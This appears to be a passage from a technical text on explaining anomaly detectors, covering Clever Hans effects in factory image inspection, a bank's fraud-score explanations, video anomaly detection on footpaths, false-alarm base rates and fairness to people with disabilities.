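A detector can also give the right answers for reasons that have nothing to do with the defect. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people watching him. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared heat maps with the outlines of the real defects and found such cases in every detector it tested. Liznerski and colleagues' heat maps also showed that some detectors relied on watermarks.

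Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues traced one of these faults to its cause in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. Their main example was a detector that adds up the squared pixel differences between a new image and the most similar normal ones. It was surprisingly good at deciding whether an image showed a defect, with an average F1 of 0.92 on five MVTec AD products (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood).

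The researchers explained the scores with relevance propagation. Most of the relevance fell on the defects, but a considerable part was scattered over the background. To find out what in the background contributed to the score, they inserted a step that converts the image into patterns ranging from coarse to fine and then back into pixels. This leaves the score unchanged but lets them calculate how much each pattern adds to it. The background's share came mostly from the finest patterns, which are differences between neighbouring pixels that look like noise.

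Kauffmann and colleagues then tested whether this mattered by changing the software that shrinks the photographs for the detector. The original program picked single pixels, while the new one smoothed neighbouring pixels together. The images improved, but the share of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. The normal test had not revealed this problem because the original program had shrunk both the test and training images.

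Suppose, for example, that a scratch changes 100 pixels by 1 each, and noise changes 50,000 pixels by 0.05 each.

| How the detector adds up differences | Scratch | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute differences | 100 | 2,500 |
| Squared differences | 100 | 125 |
| Fourth powers | 100 | 0.3 |

With squared differences, a scratched product scores 225 and an undamaged one 125, so a cut-off of 150 separates them. Smoothing removes the noise and lowers the scores to 100 and 0, so the scratched product falls below the cut-off and passes inspection. The other two rows suggest that smoothing should harm detection more with absolute differences and less with fourth powers, as Kauffmann and colleagues found.

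| Detector | F1, original program | F1, smoother program | With blur, original program | With blur, smoother program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | – | – |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The remedy was to blur every image slightly, in both training and use, to remove the fine patterns before the detector processes it. This nearly eliminated the drop and improved the original scores. Blurring might also erase hairline scratches, so a factory that looks for them should be more careful. In the made-up example, a new cut-off of 50 would also have solved the problem, but only if someone noticed that the scores had shifted.

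PatchCore can also inherit faults from the network that supplies its activations. Kauffmann and colleagues examined PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and their captions, and found that it treated chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because they had text printed on them. A classifier built on this network was 88.6% accurate overall. But on X-rays from the more varied of its two sources, it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 patients who didn't have it (40%).

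### Who decides what is normal

Every explanation in this section has the form "this differs from normal", so it depends on what the developer chose as normal. The bank compared the £200 payment with the same customer's earlier ones. It could instead have used the payments of all its customers, which might average £80 with a standard deviation of £240. The amount would then be only 0.5 standard deviations from the average. If the time of day were still 1 standard deviation away, the squared distance would fall from 17 to 1.25, and the time would account for 80% of it. The bank would probably let the payment through, and if it didn't, it would give the customer a different reason.

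A bank can't compare a new customer's payment with that customer's own history, and comparing customers with each other may make a nurse who works nights look odd. The bank should therefore say in its explanation what it compared the payment with, for example "much larger than your own payments over the past year". It should also record which period and which customers it used, as part of the data explanation.

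The normal data can also contain anomalies that nobody noticed. If last year's payments include undetected fraud, similar fraud will look normal this year. Chen et al. (2026) added defective images to the training data of several image detectors and found that their AUROC fell considerably as the share of defects rose.

An anomaly detector trained on factory images learns the background and lighting as part of what is normal, along with the product. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures, and popular detectors scored between 1.7 and 16 percentage points lower. Developers can deliberately widen what counts as normal. Roming and colleagues made some training images up to 20% brighter or darker so that a change in lighting would be less likely to count as a defect.

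Even the cut-off can be set using normal data. Roming and colleagues set aside an eighth of the undamaged images, took the 95th percentile of their patch distances, and multiplied it by 1.3 to 1.5. A product that scores just above this cut-off is unusual compared with those images, but it may still be good enough to sell.

### Explaining an alert without helping fraudsters

A rationale explanation that helps a loan applicant do better next time is harmless, but one for a fraud alert may help a thief with a stolen card avoid detection.

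The distance score is attractive because it can be explained exactly, but a fraudster could use the same explanation to get around it. Suppose the bank blocks any payment with a squared distance above 9. A fraudster who knew this limit and the customer's average and standard deviation could work out that £158 at the same time of day would pass, because it is 2.8 standard deviations away and 2.8² + 1² = 8.84. They could then take the money in several payments of that size.

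Keeping the whole explanation secret would be a poor solution, because an honest customer couldn't challenge the block and a thief can still learn a good deal by starting with small payments and increasing them until one fails.

The bank can give different people different amounts of detail. After checking the customer's identity, it can say that the amount was unusual for them and ask whether they made the payment, which they can answer without knowing the cut-off. Staff who review disputes should see the full table, with the 16, the 1 and the cut-off of 9, and so should an auditor who checks whether the software blocks some groups of customers more than others. The bank can also make the rule harder to exploit by adding a feature for the total spent in a day, so that splitting a large payment into smaller ones no longer helps.

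## Anomalies in video footage

Suppose a council's camera watches a footpath, and its software raises an alarm when someone cycles along it. The same bicycle would be normal on the road a few metres away, and might be normal on the footpath before 10 am if the council allows cycling then. An explanation of the alarm therefore has to include where and when the bicycle appeared and what usually happens there, not just that there was a bicycle.

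*EVAL* (Singh, Jones and Learned-Miller, 2023) defines an anomaly as something that differs significantly from all the normal footage of the same part of the scene.

Anomaly detectors for video are meant to find events that nobody listed in advance, such as a car on a footpath. Like anomaly detectors in factories, most learn from normal footage and score new footage by how much it differs. A council that only wanted to catch cyclists could instead use an object detector and a rule that no bicycle may enter the footpath.

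### Predicting the next frame

In one design, a network learns to predict the next frame of a video from the last few. The anomaly score is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual pixels, as with the redrawn factory images.

Suppose the training footage shows only people walking at 2 pixels per frame, and a cyclist in new footage moves at 8. The network might draw the bicycle 6 pixels behind its real position. If the bicycle's front edge is 30 pixels tall and differs from the path by 0.5 in brightness, the error at that edge adds 6 × 30 × 0.5² = 45 to the score. A walker with the same edge height and contrast, drawn one pixel out of place, adds only 7.5.

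A map of the errors would show the operator where the bicycle was. But the operator couldn't tell from the 45 whether the network failed because of the bicycle's shape or its speed, and a bush moving in the wind could add the same amount. Singh and colleagues criticize both prediction and reconstruction for this, since neither method connects the error to anything with a name. An analyst could slow the clip down until the bicycle moves 2 pixels per frame and check whether the error disappears. This would show whether speed caused the error, but someone would have to do it for every alarm.

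### Measuring speed and pose first

The second design computes named quantities and then looks for unusual values. In *Attribute-based Representations for Accurate and Interpretable Video Anomaly Detection* (2022), Reiss and Hoshen find each object in the footage and measure its velocity and, if it is a person, its pose (the positions of the joints). The anomaly score is high if normal footage contains few objects with similar values. They add a deep feature, a list of activations from CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

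The table compares this method with frame prediction and with EVAL, which also measures named quantities. The first two columns give the AUROC for individual frames, and the other two show how well each method finds the abnormal region within the frame.

| Method | Avenue, frames | ShanghaiTech, frames | Avenue, regions | ShanghaiTech, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame prediction | 85.1% | 72.8% | 19.6% | 17.0% |
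| Speed and pose | 87.8% | 85.9% | – | – |
| Speed, pose and deep feature | 93.3% | 85.1% | – | – |
| EVAL | 86.0% | 76.6% | 68.2% | 59.2% |

Avenue and ShanghaiTech are standard collections of campus footage. Removing the deep feature lowers the score by 5.5 points on Avenue but raises it by 0.8 on ShanghaiTech. The drop on Avenue may be partly because its anomalies include people throwing objects, and a bag in the air has no pose. *An Attribute-Based Method for Video Anomaly Detection* (Reiss and Hoshen, 2025) lists 85.9% on ShanghaiTech as the combined method's result, but in 2022 this was the score for speed and pose alone.

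The ShanghaiTech results count against the ICO's doubts about readable models for video. Ten seconds of colour video contains over 37 million numbers, but a few measurements of each object performed at least as well alone as with an opaque feature added. The networks that find the objects and joints are still black boxes, but an operator can check their output by watching the clip.

On Ped2, an older collection of footage of people on walkways, the combined method reached 99.1%. It didn't use pose there, presumably because the people are only about 30 pixels tall. The result therefore depends on speed and the deep feature, and gives little indication of how well a fully readable version would do.

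The usual measure, which scores detectors on whole frames, is a poor guide to explanations. Frame prediction and EVAL score within a point of each other on this measure on Avenue, but EVAL is far better at finding the right region. A detector gets full credit for a frame with a cyclist in it even if its anomaly score rose because of a tree. Singh and colleagues consider the frame measure inappropriate for methods that are supposed to locate anomalies.

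### A cyclist on the pavement in EVAL

EVAL divides the view into overlapping squares about as tall as a person and analyses each square ten frames at a time. It works as follows:

1. One network estimates which of eight kinds of object are present, including person, car and cyclist.
2. Other networks estimate the directions of movement, the speed in each direction and the share of pixels that are still.
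3. For each square, the software stores examples from the normal footage, leaving out any that are too similar to one it already has. On Ped2 it keeps about 13 per square.
4. The anomaly score of a new clip is its distance from the nearest stored example in the same square.

The distance is a sum of four parts:

distance = appearance + direction + speed + still pixels

Singh and colleagues scaled each part so that its maximum is about 1. They found that a threshold of 1.8 worked well on all their collections.

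In one example from Ped2, a cyclist rides on a pavement. The networks described a cyclist moving fast, down and to the right. The nearest stored example was a person moving slowly in the same direction, and the distance between the two was 2.19, so the software raised an alarm. An operator can read this as "a cyclist going fast, where people normally walk". Because the score is a sum, the software could also report how much each part contributed. If speed accounted for 0.8 and appearance for 0.9, the operator would know that a slow cyclist might not have triggered an alarm.

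EVAL can treat a road and a pavement differently because it stores separate examples for each square. Reiss and Hoshen's velocity and pose features don't record where an object is, so a cyclist on the road and one on the pavement could get the same score. Comparing movement only with examples from the same square also deals with perspective, which can make a walker near the camera cross more pixels per frame than a distant cyclist.

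EVAL doesn't store the time of day. If cyclists may use the path before 10 am, normal footage from the early morning will lead EVAL to treat cycling as normal all day. The council could keep separate examples for different hours, which is practical because adding examples requires no retraining.

EVAL also computes most of the distance from lists of 128 activations, rather than from the name or speed that one further layer derives from each list. Two objects with the same name can therefore be far apart, much as a leaky concept score can contain information beyond the concept it is named after. In an example from Avenue, the software compared a runner with a slow-moving object and labelled both "unknown object". The distance was 1.81, just 0.01 over the threshold. Singh and colleagues attribute the alarm to the runner's speed, which is plausible, but differences in appearance that the labels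 don't show could easily have made up that 0.01. Measuring distances between the named quantities would remove this doubt, though how much accuracy would be lost is unknown.

The paper tests the system without the appearance network. On Avenue, the region score was 69.0% with movement alone and 69.6% with all the features. On Ped2, removing the appearance network lowered the score from 87.4% to 81.6%, although that dataset was used to choose the settings. The paper says that combining all the features gives the best results on every dataset, but its table lists 75.6% for appearance alone on Avenue.

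### When the readable values are wrong

*Bounding Boxes and Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2024) describes a detector that also suggests what would have been more normal. For a bicycle in ShanghaiTech, it lists four unusual values and a likelier alternative for each:

| Quantity | Observed | Likelier, given the other values |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Bicycle | Bench |
| Size | Extra large | Extra small |
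| Speed | Lightning fast | Normal |
| Direction | East | South-west |

The third row is a useful explanation, but the first implies that a fast-moving bench would have been less surprising than a bicycle. Perhaps the object detector had mislabelled things as benches in the normal footage. The first explanation may still be faithful to the model, and a developer can see from its absurdity that the object labels need checking. The same mistake would be much harder to notice in a list of activations.

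*X-MAN* (2021) similarly describes the closest normal event and highlights the features that differ. *Tracklet-based Explainable Video Anomaly Localization* (Singh, Jones and Learned-Miller, 2024) follows each object for a short time and compares its path, appearance, size and location with those of normal objects. An operator can then check the path of a single object, such as a bicycle, whereas EVAL gives a set of overlapping squares.

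### Rules written by a language model

The third design uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. In *Follow the Rules*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2024) present AnomalyRuler, a system that needs only a few normal frames. They point out that a general model may be wrong about what is normal in a particular place. For example, GPT-4V typically treated skateboarding as normal, which would be wrong on a campus that bans it.

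A vision-language model first describes the normal frames, and a language model then turns the descriptions into rules. If the frames show people walking, for example, the rule is that walking is normal and other movement, such as riding a bicycle, is an anomaly. The system repeats this several times with different frames and keeps the rules that recur, so that one bad description has less effect.

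AnomalyRuler then checks new footage:

1. The vision-language model describes each frame.
2. The software marks a frame as abnormal if its description contains a keyword from the rules, such as "riding".
3. It smooths these marks over time, since a cyclist doesn't vanish for a single frame.
4. It edits the descriptions to agree with the smoothed marks.
5. A language model receives the rules, the edited description and the preliminary answer, checks them against each other and writes its reasoning.

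Suppose the descriptions of five frames mention riding, riding, walking, riding and riding. Smoothing marks all five as abnormal, and the software adds "There is a person riding" to the third description. The final explanation for that frame may then describe someone riding a bicycle. This is probably true, but the model that processed the frame did not report it. In the opposite case, the software deletes a bicycle that the model reported.

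The smoothing can also fail because its threshold is the average of the clip's own values. If every description in a clip mentions riding, all the values equal the average and none exceeds it. The whole clip then counts as normal under the published formula, and the software removes mentions of riding from every description.

The list of matched keywords is a better rationale for the preliminary answer than the final paragraph, because it shows exactly how the software reached that answer. For example, four of the five descriptions contained "riding", which is on the list. But a keyword doesn't record where something happens, so if the camera also covers a road, normal frames will contain cyclists and "riding" may never get onto the list.

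*VERA* (Ye, Liu and He, 2024) uses questions instead of rules. It learns a set of simple questions about abnormal patterns and puts them into the prompt of a vision-language model, whose weights stay the same. The model uses these questions to score each segment of the video. Further steps use the surrounding footage to turn the segment scores into frame scores. Ye and colleagues report that the learned questions significantly improve both detection and explanations.

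### Accuracy on crime footage and how researchers grade the text

Much of this work uses UCF-Crime, a collection of real CCTV footage of crimes and accidents, or XD-Violence, a collection of film clips. Many detectors for these collections train on both normal and abnormal videos, with one label per video. Training raises the scores of the most suspicious moments in the abnormal videos. The resulting detectors learn general signs of trouble that don't depend on the place, so they may not flag someone cycling calmly on a footpath.

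*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) tested seven detectors that produce scores without any text. The most accurate, GlanceVAD, had an AUROC of 91.8% on UCF-Crime and an average precision of 89.2% on XD-Violence. Unlike AUROC, average precision depends on how common the anomalies are. DSANet was next, with 89.4% and 87.0%. Small leads mean little, because the paper's retrained copy of another detector, MGFN, scored 80.8% on UCF-Crime, while MGFN's developers had reported 87.0%. These results provide a baseline for the detection accuracy of systems that write explanations, but they don't measure the explanations.

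To grade the text, researchers need to know what a good explanation would contain. *Exploring What Why and How* (2024) provides videos annotated with the causes of their anomalies, and a measure, AnomEval, for grading a model's answers. These can show whether a model can identify the cause of an anomaly, such as a child running into the road and making a car swerve. But a system could get full marks for describing the accident even if something else, such as the type of street, triggered its alarm. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev cite a study by Liu and Ma that found that video detectors do use the background as a cue.

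### Whether the text explains the alarm

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev say that most systems of this kind produce the score and the description in separate branches. They use Holmes-VAU, which describes anomalies in words, to demonstrate the problem. They gave it a video of a robbery, then a second prompt telling it to ignore a particular person. The description changed but still mentioned that person, and the anomaly scores were nearly identical.

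The text can therefore change while the score stays the same, so the text doesn't determine the score. The description of the robbery may still be correct. The experiment changed the instructions but not the footage, so it doesn't show whether the description depends on the evidence.

The direct test for our footpath would be to edit the bicycle out of the video, leave the rider walking, and run the system again. If the score stayed high, the bicycle didn't cause the alarm, even if the text gave it as the reason. If the text still mentioned a bicycle, it wasn't based on the footage. If the score fell and the text changed too, the explanation would have passed, although the bicycle could still have affected the score and the text separately. For systems that write their reasons, nobody appears to have published a test that checks both the score and the text after each edit.

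D'Amicantonio and Bondarev note that VERA is a partial exception because its questions help produce the score. A developer could delete the question about vehicles and see whether the alarm disappears. But a developer can't see how the model weighs its answers, and adjusting for surrounding footage can change the score after the model has generated its explanation.

### Removing content from the detector's input

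A description may have nothing to do with the detector's score, so D'Amicantonio and Bondarev's own method tests the detector itself instead. A vision-language model lists the people and objects in each training video, their actions and the results. The researchers train one network to predict these lists from a video's activations and another to alter the activations to match a list. They can then delete items from a list, alter the activations to match and pass them to the unchanged detector.

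On UCF-Crime, deleting every chain of events that led to an outcome lowered the AUROC of six detectors by 4.2 to 6.8 points. Deleting the same number of random items changed the activations about as much, but lowered AUROC by at most 1.1 points and raised it by up to 1.5 for three of the detectors. Swapping in content from other videos showed clearer differences between detectors. It lowered AUROC by 37.5 points for DSANet and only 4.0 for UR-DMU, so two detectors with fairly similar accuracy can depend on quite different things.

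This is good evidence that the detectors respond to something related to the events, but I'm less sure that they respond to the listed events themselves. Real and random deletions differed only when the researchers had trained the first network to react strongly to the deletion of outcomes, and that training used labels marking which videos are abnormal. Deleting the robbery might therefore also remove a general trace of "abnormal video". D'Amicantonio and Bondarev warn against interpreting the result as the removal of a concept.

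The method wouldn't help the cyclist much either. It describes a detector's behaviour over a whole collection of videos, and deleting a single item from an outcome chain changed the AUROC by at most 0.28 points. The lists also depend on which model generates them. Lists from three models matched fairly well on what was in a video but poorly on which events led to which.

### How many alarms are real

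The council's safety explanation needs a number that none of these accuracy figures provides, the share of alarms that are right. Suppose 1 clip in 10,000 shows a true incident, and the detector catches 99% of incidents and wrongly flags 1% of normal clips. In a million clips:

| | Clips | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 99 |
| Normal clips | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

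Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are correct, or about 1%. Most are false because normal clips are so much more common than anomalous ones, not because the detector is poor. Catching 99% of anomalies while flagging 1% of normal clips implies an AUROC of at least 98%, far above the published results on Avenue and ShanghaiTech.

Catching the last 1% of incidents would hardly change the result. Reducing the false alarms would:

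| Normal clips wrongly flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 50% |

If each clip lasts ten seconds, one camera produces 8,640 clips a day and about 86 false alarms. Together, a hundred cameras produce about one false alarm every ten seconds. The region measure in the first table is no stricter, since it averages over settings with up to one false detection per frame. At 25 frames a second, that allows up to 90,000 false detections an hour, though many of them would belong to the same alarm.

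If 99 alarms in 100 are false, nearly all the written explanations an operator reads will give reasons for suspecting someone who did nothing wrong, and a fluent paragraph takes longer to dismiss than a short label such as "cyclist, fast". The council should test the detector on its own cameras and publish the number of alarms per day and the share that staff confirmed. It should also have someone watch a random sample of unflagged clips to estimate how many incidents the detector misses.

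### Age and disability

Speed and pose have a fairness advantage because they leave out skin colour and clothing. Adding a deep feature may reintroduce both. On ShanghaiTech, the readable version was just as accurate without the deep feature, so an organisation with similar footage would have little justification for including it.

How people move depends partly on their age and health. *VelocityNet* (2025) sorts people into four groups (halted, slow, normal and fast) and assesses them relative to the density of the crowd around them, so someone who stops to rest in a moving crowd could easily count as an anomaly. EVAL's eight kinds of object don't include wheelchairs, so the software might label one as an unknown object or even a cyclist. Singh and colleagues say that unfamiliar objects usually produce distinctive activations. This helps with detecting anomalies, but it could also cause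 a wheelchair user to be flagged if the normal footage contains no wheelchairs.

The overall rate of false alarms can hide this. Suppose 10,000 people use the path, 200 of them with a walking aid. The software wrongly flags 20 of those 200 and 80 of the other 9,800. The overall rate is 1%, as before, but people with walking aids are about 12 times as likely as other people to set off a false alarm.

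For unconventional data, such as readings from a phone's motion sensors, the ICO wants organisations to record what attribute the data represents and how it could count as evidence. The council should do the same for speed and pose. Slow walking may be meant to indicate loitering, but arthritis could just as easily cause it. If the council can't explain why slowness is evidence of an incident, it should stop using slowness as a signal. With named quantities, the council can at least find out how many alarms came from slowness alone, whereas an opaque score would show only that some people set off more alarms than others.

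The council can also add footage of people with wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames to the normal examples. In EVAL, one example per square may be enough, because the score depends only on the nearest example. But for the same reason, a single unnoticed cyclist in the normal footage would make later cyclists in the same squares look normal.

Hiding people's identities doesn't solve the problem. *Guided Zero-Shot Anomaly Explanation for Anonymized Crowd Video Monitoring* (Asres, Jiao and Omlin, 2026) disguises whole bodies, then gives the operator the type of anomaly, a heat map and a description of the scene. This protects privacy, but a person's speed would probably still be visible.

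A cyclist who learns that riding on the path triggered the alarm can use the road next time. A person with a limp can't act on "unusual movement" in the same way, so the explanation mainly gives them a reason to complain. The council should make it easy to complain and keep the measured values with the clip, so that whoever reviews the complaint can see what caused the alarm.
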